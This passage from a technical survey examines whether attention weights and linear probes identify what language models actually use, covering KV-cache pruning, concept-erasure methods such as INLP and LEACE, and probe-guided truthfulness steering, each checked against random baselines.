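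Their method, H2O, gives the cache a fixed size. Half of the places go to the most recent tokens and the other half to "heavy hitters", the tokens with the most attention so far. After step $t$, the score of token $j$ is

$$F_j(t) = \sum_{i=j}^{t} A_{i,j}$$

Once the cache is full, each new token replaces an older one with a low score. The deletion is permanent, so a discarded token is unavailable even if it becomes important later.

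*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compresses a long prompt once, before the model starts to answer. It adds up the attention that each earlier token receives from a short window at the end of the prompt (16 to 64 tokens in the experiments). Each attention head keeps its highest-scoring tokens and the window. FastV, from *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024), applies the idea to models that take images as input. These models turn an image into hundreds of visual tokens. After an early layer, FastV drops the visual tokens that receive the least attention.

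All three methods rank tokens by attention weight alone and ignore their value vectors. For example, a head might have three tokens in its cache, each with a value vector that has, for simplicity, a single entry. The head's output is the sum of the tokens' contributions, which is 1.0 here.

| Token | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Output after deleting the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
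| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.67 |

Token A gets most of the attention but contributes nothing, because its value vector is zero (in a real model, it would be near zero). A method that keeps the two tokens with the most attention keeps A and B and deletes C, which supplies 40% of the output.

Yet deleting C changes the output by only 0.33, less than deleting either of the other tokens. Deleting A would raise the output from 1.0 to 2.5, because the remaining weights have to add up to one again, so B's weight would rise to 0.75 and C's to 0.25. In this example, the attention weights identify the right token to delete even though they are a misleading guide to what each token contributes. Other values can reverse that result, as a later example shows.

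### Where the engineers got the idea

Neither H2O nor SnapKV cites the two 2019 papers on attention as explanation. H2O builds on earlier observations that most attention weights are tiny, and it cites SpAtten, a 2021 hardware design that already selected tokens by accumulated attention. FastV's developers also started from an observation, their own, that attention to visual tokens is very inefficient in the deeper layers. These engineers arrived at their heuristic through work on efficiency and supported it with their own measurements. They don't seem to have adopted a similar claim from the explanation debate while ignoring the objections to it.

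Zhang and colleagues found that over 95% of attention weights in almost every layer of OPT, a family of language models, were below 1% of the largest weight in their row. A small set of tokens, which they called heavy hitters, also received most of the accumulated attention. When they masked these tokens, accuracy collapsed. This suggests that heavy hitters matter, but they compared the masked model only with the intact one. Masking the same number of other tokens would have shown whether heavy hitters matter more than the rest.

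H2O performed well on benchmarks. With 20% of the cache, OPT-30B scored 84% on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, compared with 85% for the full cache and 48% when the model kept only recent tokens. The other baselines in the main experiments used fixed patterns of positions. None filled the heavy hitters' half of the cache with random older tokens, so the gain could come partly from keeping any older tokens. A comparison with StreamingLLM partly addresses this. StreamingLLM keeps recent tokens and the first few tokens of the text, regardless of how much attention they have accumulated, and H2O predicted a long text better at every cache size tested.

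Li and colleagues measured what share of the prompt tokens that get high attention during the answer had already been selected using the window at the end of the prompt. They call this share the hit rate. It was high, so attention at the end of a prompt predicts attention during the answer. But the hit rate is based only on attention, so it can't test whether the model needs those tokens.

One of SnapKV's experiments shows that high attention scores alone don't identify all the tokens a model needs. A model that kept only the top-scoring tokens might retrieve the start of a number but make up the rest. Li and colleagues suggest that attention concentrates on the first part of a detail, while the model copies the remainder from the neighboring tokens. They therefore smoothed the scores over neighboring positions, which greatly improved the retrieval of five-digit numbers from long lists.

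With this addition, Mistral-7B kept 1,024 tokens from prompts that averaged about 13,000, and most scores on LongBench, a set of 16 long-text tasks, changed little. The score for summarizing government reports was an exception, dropping from 32.9 to 25.9. SnapKV beat H2O on 11 of the 16 tasks with a quarter of H2O's cache. These results show that the method is useful, but Li and colleagues didn't compare it with random selection either.

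### Random selection does better on many image tasks

Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, added that baseline for images. They tested FastV and SparseVLM, which also uses attention between text and image. The model they used, LLaVA-1.5-7B, represents an image as 576 visual tokens. They compared both methods with two simple alternatives, keeping random tokens and averaging neighboring ones (pooling). The table shows average performance on eight benchmarks as a percentage of the unpruned model's.

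| Method | 144 tokens kept | 64 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Pooling | 96.4 | 87.6 |
| SparseVLM | 93.5 | 87.3 |
| FastV | 89.8 | 78.2 |
| FastV within windows | 93.2 | 87.2 |
| FastV reversed | 70.8 | 61.8 |

FastV did worse than random selection on seven of the eight benchmarks with 144 tokens and on all eight with 64. SparseVLM did worse on six of the eight with 144 tokens. Wen and colleagues write that "many existing approaches" do worse than random selection, but this table covers only two published methods. It also doesn't show how much the random results vary between draws, though FastV's deficit is large and consistent across benchmarks.

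The reversed version of FastV, which keeps the tokens with the least attention, did far worse than everything else, so attention does carry information about which tokens matter. FastV still does worse than random selection, partly because attention depends on a token's position. In 8,910 examples, the tokens near the end of the sequence, which represent the bottom of the image, received much more attention than the others, and FastV kept them far more often. Random selection covers the whole image evenly.

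To test this explanation, Wen and colleagues divided the image into windows and kept the most attended tokens in each. This recovered 3.4 points with 144 tokens and 9 points with 64. The gains support their explanation, but the windowed version still scored about 2 points below random selection at both token counts. Even when the tokens were spread evenly, choosing among neighbors by attention brought no overall benefit.

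The results also depend on the task. On TextVQA, where the model has to read text in a photograph, FastV scored 53.6 with 144 tokens, random selection 51.7, and SparseVLM 54.9. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present in the image, FastV scored 71.8 and random selection 79.4. Wen and colleagues also tried combining FastV's attention score with a score based on how similar each visual token is to the last token. On POPE, similarity alone scored 82.8, and adding attention only lowered the score. On TextVQA, every mixture did better than either score alone, but by 1.2 points at most.

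Attention may help a little more when a question refers to one image among several. In a test with up to ten images, FastV beat random selection in four of five settings, but by less than three points. None of the methods worked well when the model had to draw a box around a named object. After losing 77.8% of its visual tokens, the model kept 23.2% of its original performance with random selection, 18.8% with FastV and 4.8% with SparseVLM.

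Reading the weights also slows these methods down. FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, doesn't produce the complete table of weights, so these methods have to use slower code in the layers where they prune. On LLaVA-Next-7B, which turns an image into as many as 2,880 visual tokens, FastV reduced arithmetic operations to 12.8% of the original, but the running time only roughly halved, from about 36 minutes to 18.

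### Does attention track what the model uses?

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, tested directly, in a preregistered study, whether a model depends on the tokens with high attention. They divided images from TextVQA into 16 patches and blocked the keys and values of one patch $u$ at a time. The patch's causal importance is the resulting drop in the log-probability of the correct answer:

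$$\Delta_{\text{task}}(u) = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{full cache}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{cache without } u)$$

Their main hypothesis was about pixel decodability, which is how well a separately trained network can reconstruct an image patch from the patch's keys and values. A model might be expected to use a patch that its cache preserves in detail. They used attention as a positive control, to check that the experiment could detect a relationship if there was one.

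The tests used Gemma-4-12B, which feeds image data straight into the language model, and InternVL3.5-8B, which first processes it with a separate vision encoder. Within 72 held-out images, attention correlated with causal importance at +0.113 in Gemma and +0.120 in InternVL after adjustment for texture and position, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. The correlations for pixel decodability were −0.009 and −0.052, and both intervals include zero. Attention was therefore the better predictor of importance, but it accounted for only about 1% of the variation in importance between patches.

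Zhou and colleagues then deleted several patches at once. The table shows the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer, so lower numbers are better. The decodability scores are adjusted for texture, attention and position.

| Patches deleted | Gemma, lowest attention | Gemma, random | Gemma, highest decodability | InternVL, lowest attention | InternVL, random | InternVL, highest decodability |
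|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 16 | 0.25 | 1.46 | 1.16 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 1.54 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.68 | 3.04 | 3.20 | 0.83 | 3.53 | 2.95 |
| 12 of 16 | 2.84 | 5.17 | 5.49 | 2.49 | 6.35 | 5.35 |

Selecting patches by attention beat random deletion in every case, often by a lot. Gemma answered 66% of the questions correctly with the full image. With half of the patches deleted, it answered 56% correctly when they were selected by attention and 33% when they were selected at random. Selecting by decodability did no better than random. Attention also won every comparison when the researchers deleted individual tokens instead of patches. In that test, highly decodable tokens were somewhat safer to delete when half or more of the tokens were removed, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

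The correlation is only about 0.11 despite such a large advantage partly because deleting one patch is a noisy measurement. If two patches contain the same information, removing either one may do no harm, and both will look unimportant. The two models' importance scores correlated at only +0.12, even for identical images and questions, which suggests that no signal could do much better on this measure. Deleting many patches at once averages out some of the noise and exposes information that several patches share.

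Both studies found that attention beats random selection on TextVQA when the model keeps a moderate number of tokens, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The studies used different models and different attention scores. Wen and colleagues used FastV's original score, which comes from the last token, while Zhou and colleagues averaged over all the question's tokens and three layers. Neither study separates the effects of these differences, and the TextVQA result doesn't show that attention would beat random selection on the tasks where FastV did worse.

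An exploratory analysis by Zhou and colleagues suggests why attention might work well for choosing tokens in a text-reading task. For 34 images with two questions each, they compared the tokens that attention would keep for each question. In Gemma, the overlap (shared tokens divided by all tokens in either set) was between 0.87 and 0.95. Attention seems to select prominent parts of the image whatever the question is. In TextVQA the answer is usually written somewhere in the image, so keeping the prominent text may be enough. SnapKV's developers found more variation in text-only prompts, where different questions about the same document led heads to select different tokens.

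### Scoring the deletion itself

If the aim is to delete tokens with little effect, a method can try to estimate that effect instead of using attention as a proxy. For one head at one step, the arithmetic is simple. Let $r$ be the head's output and $r'$ the output after deleting token $j$, which has weight $A_j$ and value $v_j$. The other weights grow by a factor of $1/(1-A_j)$, so

$$r' = \frac{r - A_j v_j}{1 - A_j}, \qquad r' - r = \frac{A_j}{1 - A_j}\,(r - v_j)$$

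The effect of deleting a token depends on its attention weight and on how far its value is from the head's output. If the three tokens in the earlier example keep their weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 but their values change to 1, 0 and 4, the output is still 1.0. Deleting token A then has no effect, because its value equals the output, even though it receives 60% of the attention. Any method that ranks tokens by attention would keep A and delete another token.

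This score uses only quantities already available in the head, but it describes a single head at a single step. Later layers may magnify or cancel the change, and a token that makes no difference now may matter to a later query. The measurement by Zhou and colleagues accounts for later layers because it measures the effect on the model's final answer. However, it requires the correct answer and another run of the model for every patch, so it is suitable for evaluating a method but not for running one.

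Zhou and colleagues also tried to predict this measurement from signals that take less compute to obtain. They fitted a linear model to 13 of them, including attention from several layers, position, texture and the amount of text in each patch. On new images, the correlation between its predictions and causal importance was 0.07 in Gemma and 0.06 in InternVL. Attention alone reached 0.09 and 0.13, so the extra signals didn't help.

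Other recent methods estimate what deleting a cache entry would lose by checking whether the rest of the cache can replace it. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2026 method that uses regression on the value vectors to find redundant entries, and KVzip (2025), which scores entries by how much they help the model reconstruct the original text. Both papers report real savings. The negative result for pixel decodability doesn't count against these methods, because they are built to recover the model's own features or its text, not image pixels.

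## Linear probes used to remove a concept from a model

Gradients and attention weights come from the model itself. A linear probe is a second, much smaller model that researchers train to read a property from the first one. To find out whether a language model represents parts of speech, for example, they freeze the model, run sentences through it and save the vector $h_i$ that it computes for each word. They then train a linear classifier to predict the word's label from the vector:

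$$\hat y_i = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_i + b)$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. If the probe correctly labels words in new sentences, the vectors contain part-of-speech information that a linear classifier can extract.

A model may not use the information that a probe can decode from it. Zhou and colleagues used a separately trained network to measure how well pixels could be decoded, and this hardly predicted which image patches a model's answer depended on. But engineers can also use probes to change how a model behaves, because each row of a probe's matrix $A$ is a direction in the space of vectors. Some have used probes to choose attention heads for steering a model, and others have deleted a probe's direction to make a model ignore a concept such as gender.

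### Control tasks

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. The word "the" is almost always a determiner, so a probe that recognizes individual words can memorize their tags. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task that assigns each distinct word a random tag and uses that tag in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorizing them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

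On the first layer of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, 26.0 points, is its selectivity. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

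*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. Its own prompt-based probe had looked selective in other tests but scored 74.5% on a control task, which uses random labels. Researchers still use control tasks, and some adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer. States from early in the reasoning recover it more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. All 50 probes in the main results beat a control that shuffled the labels within each position.

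A selective probe shows that the property is in the vectors, but a different test is needed to determine whether the model uses it (the second of the four links).

### Deleting the gender direction

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. Arithmetic on these vectors can solve analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but it also produced the stereotype in the paper's title.

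Differences between pairs such as "he" and "she" gave them a gender direction $g$, and they measured a word's bias by how far its vector $w$ extends along it. For words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", they deleted that component:

$$w' = w - (w \cdot g)\,g$$

They found this direction from word pairs, without training a probe, but they took the same design step of deleting the direction that measures the concept.

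After the deletion, neutral words have zero bias by this measure, regardless of what else remains in their vectors. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, therefore looked for gender in other ways. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male and half female, and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the original gender bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

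After the gender direction was deleted, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg point out that the deletion leaves most similarities between words unchanged. They conclude that the gender direction can be used to measure a word's gender association but does not determine it. Bolukbasi and colleagues had seen part of this problem. They called such associations between neutral words "indirect bias" and made reducing them one of their goals.

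### Deleting one direction after another

If one direction isn't enough, a natural response is to look for more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows for a concept with two values.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the concept, and scale its direction $w$ to length one.
2. Multiply every vector by $P = I - ww^\top$, which deletes the component along $w$. The vectors now lie in the probe's nullspace, where its output no longer varies.
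3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors and delete its direction too.
4. Stop when no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common value.

On word embeddings, 35 rounds of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender bias from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Ravfogel and colleagues expected this and stated that INLP protects only against linear classifiers.

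They also removed race from a classifier that predicts the sentiment of tweets. When positive and negative tweets had the same mix of Black and white authors, accuracy fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. When 80% of the positive tweets came from Black authors and 80% of the negative ones from white authors, accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.67. Some loss was expected, because the classifier could no longer use race as a clue. But 0.67 is well below the 0.76 it had reached when race didn't help predict sentiment, so INLP had probably removed information about sentiment as well.

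### A perfect probe with the wrong direction

*Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) shows that a probe for a concept can learn to use the task's features even in a setup that should be ideal for the probe. In this setup, the concept and the task have separate features, and the concept's features alone are enough to predict the concept perfectly.

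Suppose each vector has two entries, with the concept on the axis (1, 0) and the task feature on (0, 1). The sign of the first entry gives the concept label, and the sign of the second gives the task label. The data consist of six examples: (1, 0.75), (3, 1), (3, −1) and the same three with their signs reversed. A task classifier that uses only the second entry ignores the concept and classifies all six examples correctly.

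Probes with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) both predict the concept perfectly. Common training methods yield the second because they maximize the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. The examples nearest to both boundaries are (1, 0.75) and (−1, −0.75). They are at distance 1 from the first probe's boundary and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 1.25 from the second's.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, in general, a maximum-margin probe puts some weight on the task features as long as those features separate the concept labels among the examples nearest to the ideal probe's boundary. This weight does not improve the probe's accuracy. Logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin solution on separable data if training continues long enough.

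In the example, the first INLP step deletes the direction (0.8, 0.6):

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

The concept axis (1, 0) becomes (0.36, −0.48), which is 60% of its original length, and the task axis (0, 1) becomes (−0.48, 0.64), which is 80%. Both now lie on the same line, so the second entry, which the task classifier uses, mixes the concept with the task feature.

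| Example (concept, task) | Second entry before | Second entry after |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1 | −0.80 |
| (3, −1) | −1 | −2.08 |
| (1, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| (−1, −0.75) | −0.75 | 0 |
| (−3, 1) | 1 | 2.08 |
| (−3, −1) | −1 | 0.80 |

The classifier now gets (3, 1) and (−3, −1) wrong. For the four examples with a strong concept value, its output depends entirely on the concept that INLP was supposed to remove. A second probe can still partly read the concept from the remaining line. Deleting that line too turns every vector into (0, 0), which destroys both features.

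Vectors in real models have hundreds of entries, so they take more rounds to collapse. Kumar and colleagues prove that a round shortens the vectors whenever it deletes a direction in which they have a nonzero component.

### Removing a concept that the classifier never used

To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the concept had only one value, so it could not help them predict the label. Removing the concept should therefore leave them unchanged. Three tasks used real data and the language model RoBERTa: detecting contradictions between sentences, with the presence of negation words as the concept; detecting tweets that mention another user, with gender as the concept; and predicting the sentiment of tweets, with race as the concept. A fourth dataset was synthetic.

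They ran INLP with the classifiers frozen, on data with different degrees of correlation between task and concept. On the synthetic data, accuracy eventually fell to chance (50%) at every level of correlation, and fell faster when the correlation was stronger. Accuracy on contradiction detection also fell to chance unless task and concept were uncorrelated. On the two Twitter tasks, accuracy dropped below 60% when task and concept were correlated.

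Stopping INLP as soon as accuracy drops doesn't solve the problem. In one synthetic dataset, where the two labels agreed for 80% of examples, accuracy began to drop at about the seventh round. By then, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger shift than before INLP.

These results also undermine amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021 to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can detect. The method removes the property, originally with INLP, and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. Kumar and colleagues' classifiers got worse after losing a concept they had never used, so a researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that they relied on it.

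### What LEACE guarantees

Later methods find the direction without training a probe. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) takes the difference between the average vectors of the two groups and projects out that direction. This single projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to detect as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the rest of the embedding less.

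*LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) explains why such a projection can be enough. It proves that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss (including cross-entropy), exactly when every class has the same average vector. LEACE equalizes the averages with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

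Here $W$ rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions in which the rescaled data varies with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, LEACE deletes one direction.

In the six-example dataset, the averages differ along the direction (0.99, 0.11), much closer to the concept axis than the probe's direction, (0.8, 0.6). The averages depend on all the examples, whereas the probe's direction depended only on the nearest two. With an ordinary projection, which gives slightly different numbers from LEACE's formula, the second entries become 0.64 for (1, 0.75), 0.67 for (3, 1) and −1.31 for (3, −1). The mirror images get the same values with opposite signs, and the task classifier labels all six examples correctly.

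This example also shows the guarantee's limits. Both concept groups now average zero, but a nonlinear rule can still identify the positive group perfectly by selecting the examples with a value between 0 and 1 or below −1. Even a threshold at zero classifies four of the six examples correctly, because the guarantee concerns convex losses, not accuracy. The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to fit LEACE.

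LEACE was tested on short biographies, with a classifier that predicted each person's profession from vectors computed by BERT, an early transformer. Erasing gender from the vectors reduced accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier on the altered vectors, the gap rose to 0.158.

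### Amnesic probing with better tools

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the amnesic probing experiments with the newer methods. They removed three grammatical properties from BERT and measured how often it still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

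| Deleted from BERT | Grammatical relations | Fine parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Property, with INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, as many directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, with LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, as many directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 |

INLP deleted between 240 and 779 directions, and for two of the properties, deleting random directions did more damage. The collapse in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses those two properties. LEACE deleted 12 to 45 directions and did more damage than its random control every time. The LEACE results suggest a much smaller role for grammar than the original INLP figures did, but they are better evidence that grammar plays a role.

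A control that removes random directions rules out general damage, but it doesn't fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection. The directions that separate nouns from verbs may also carry information about meaning, and removing the same number of random directions would remove much less of it. As a second control, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues added the correct grammatical labels back to the vectors after erasure with LEACE. Accuracy rose to about 97%, so most of the information BERT had lost seems to have been grammatical.

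INLP remains popular. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found 125 papers since 2024 that cite it without mentioning either alternative. But INLP can fail to remove what it targets. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tried to erase the information that lets a probe distinguish a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Another linear method, RLACE, reduced the probe's AUC to about 0.5, which is chance level, in all five models. After 32 rounds of INLP, the AUC was still between 0.58 and 0.75.

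Other recent papers use LEACE more carefully. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares it with random erasure of matched energy. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to concepts that can be absent, such as a symptom, and treats erasure as ill-defined for concepts such as gender.

### Correlated concepts and perfect erasers

Kumar and colleagues blamed the probe, but a method that doesn't use one has a related problem. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others.

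A score that measures only the diagnosis must therefore be higher, on average, for images with a tube. LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. A linear score that still detects collapsed lungs can meet this constraint only by treating images with and without a tube differently, which makes the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear scores whenever the task and the concept are correlated.

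After LEACE, a linear probe for the tube had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as LEACE guarantees. An attacker who knew each patient's diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870. A linear classifier's AUC for the diagnosis fell from 0.907 to 0.731, but a small neural network's fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the diagnostic information remained in nonlinear form.

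Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the averages separately among patients with and without a collapsed lung. This raised the linear classifier's AUC to 0.865 and left the attacker's almost unchanged at 0.767. TC-LEACE isn't designed to hide what can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis itself. Ravfogel and colleagues had already refined INLP in a similar way, by training each probe on examples with a single task label. On 85 pairs of attributes in face photographs, TC-LEACE's advantage appeared mainly for strongly correlated pairs, and the overall gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

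Another proposal, SPLICE, removes the concept while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task label. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) expect SPLICE to do better than LEACE when the model's last layer stays frozen or is retrained with regularization. They also prove that the choice between the two methods makes no difference when a linear classifier is retrained on the erased vectors without regularization, because any two projections that delete the same directions then lead to identical predictions.

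Nonlinear classifiers can recover more of the erased concept than linear ones. On the photographs, a linear classifier's AUC after LEACE was 0.538 to 0.554 on new data, but a small neural network reached 0.863 to 0.903. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, address this by training an encoder to minimize a measure of dependence that includes nonlinear relationships. They found that earlier nonlinear methods still let a suitable classifier recover part of the concept. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) also trains new classifiers on the erased vectors to measure leakage. Such a test can reveal leakage but can't rule it out, because a stronger classifier might find what it missed.

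Linear erasure can be enough when the application compares vectors in a simple way. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to remove information about a document's language from its embedding, so that a search would match Swiss court summaries by case and not by language. Retrieval of the matching summary improved in every comparison except one, where it was already perfect.

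## Linear probes used to choose where to steer a model toward truthful answers

Steering adds a direction to a model's vectors while it generates text, to push its answers toward some behavior without changing any weights. An engineer has to choose where to add the direction, and a model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 possible heads.

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) uses linear probes to choose which attention heads to steer to make a model's answers more truthful. Its method, ITI, relies on the heuristic that a head is a good place to steer if a probe can distinguish true answers from false ones using that head's output.

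### How ITI chooses heads and edits them

The steps below describe how Wang and Veitch (2025) ran ITI on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used data from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

1. Give the model questions paired with truthful and untruthful answers, and save the output of every head (128 numbers) at the last token.
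2. Train a logistic regression probe on each head to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
3. Keep the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
4. For each of these heads, find the direction $u_h$ from the average output for untruthful answers to the average for truthful ones. Measure the standard deviation $\sigma_h$ of the outputs along it.
5. While the model writes an answer, shift the head's output $o_h$ at every new token:

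$$o_h \leftarrow o_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h u_h$$

Each chosen head's output moves $\alpha$ standard deviations in the "truthful" direction. The shift is the same for every question. It reaches the residual stream through the head's output matrix $W_h$, so a layer's total contribution changes by $\alpha \sum_h \sigma_h W_h u_h$, summed over the chosen heads.

ITI raised Alpaca's truthfulness on the benchmark from 32.5% to 65.1%. The figure of 16 heads comes from Wang and Veitch; the original experiments on LLaMA-7B worked best with 48. ITI's developers compared their directions with random ones, and steering their chosen heads with steering every head. They did not report results for steering the same number of randomly chosen heads, so it remained unclear whether the probes had found good places to steer or any small set of heads would have worked as well.

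### Random heads fail with ITI's own edit

Wang and Veitch ran that baseline first. They drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, computed ITI's vectors for each set and tried a range of steering strengths. Two fine-tuned language models graded the answers, one for truthfulness and the other for informativeness. The main score was the product of the two average grades, because a model can avoid false answers by declining every question, but then it gives no useful information.

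The heads chosen by the probes scored much higher than the random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). Steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. ITI therefore met the standard that HINT had failed to meet in visual question answering.

However, Wang and Veitch suspected the comparison was unfair to the random heads. ITI computes its edit from the same activations the probes are trained on. If a head's outputs for true and false answers hardly differ, its probe will be inaccurate, and its direction $u_h$ will be mostly noise.

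A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that head outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the 128 dimensions, and that there are 1,000 answers of each kind. In head A, the true averages are 2 apart. The best linear probe is 84% accurate, and the direction estimated from the data has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the true one. In head B, the true averages are 0.1 apart. The best linear probe is 52% accurate, and the sampling noise in the estimated difference has a length of about 0.5, five times the real difference. The estimated direction therefore has a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the true one. ITI would push head B in a nearly random direction, and we would learn very little from the failure about whether a better push there could work.

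### Random heads succeed with an optimized edit

To remove this handicap, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit at each location. They rearranged the data into pairs, with a truthful answer $y^+$ and an untruthful answer $y^-$ to the same question $x$, and trained the edit with IPO, a method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. IPO minimizes

$$\sum_i \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)\,/\,\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

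where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability for an answer and $\pi$ is the edited model's. The loss rewards the edit for favoring the truthful answer, but only up to a margin set by $\tau$, which discourages larger changes than necessary.

The edit itself is a restricted form of LoRA, a technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. In each layer it adds

$$(a \cdot o) \sum_h W_h b_h$$

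to the residual stream, where $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in that layer. The trained vector $b_h$ takes the place of ITI's $\sigma_h u_h$, and $a \cdot o$ takes the place of the fixed strength $\alpha$. To confine the edit to certain heads, Wang and Veitch set $b_h$ to zero for all the others.

To set an upper bound, they first trained the edit with no restriction on the heads. This "full" version gave a nearly perfect trade-off between truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI's. They then restricted the edit to the 16 heads chosen by the probes, and it did about as well. But it was often just as effective when they trained it on the same random sets of heads that had failed before. Without that last test, the success of the probe-chosen heads would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located in them.

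Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behavior, so Wang and Veitch also tried editing one head at a time. Of 24 heads drawn at random, five worked as well as tuning the full model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If the sample is representative, roughly 200 of Alpaca's 1,024 heads would work as well, but with so few draws the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430.

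This last experiment is limited evidence against using probes to choose heads. The other 19 heads did not match the full model, so the choice still matters when steering a single head. A random draw of 24 heads also has only about a 31% chance of including any of the 16 that the probes ranked highest. The experiment therefore shows that steering can work well at a head without an accurate probe, but not whether it works well more often at heads with accurate probes.

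Only $b$ is restricted to the chosen heads, while $a$ can read the outputs of every head in the layer. Wang and Veitch allowed this deliberately because they wanted the best possible edit, but it means that an edit that writes only to random heads may still get its strength from more informative heads in the same layer.

### Passing a random baseline for the wrong reason

Wang and Veitch's first comparison varied the quality of the edit as well as its location. Every set of heads was edited by the same method, but that method produces a good edit only where the probe is accurate. The chosen heads did best because ITI's edit works there, though the natural reading of the result was that truthfulness is located there.

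Whether this matters depends on what the baseline is for. Following the probes does improve ITI, which is what an engineer who plans to use ITI needs to know. A researcher who wants to know whether those heads are special needs an edit whose quality doesn't depend on the probe. So does an engineer who wants to use the same heads with another editing method, or to monitor them for signs of dishonesty. Wang and Veitch point out that monitoring would require the location to be unique, or at least necessary, because otherwise a change elsewhere could alter the model's behavior unnoticed.

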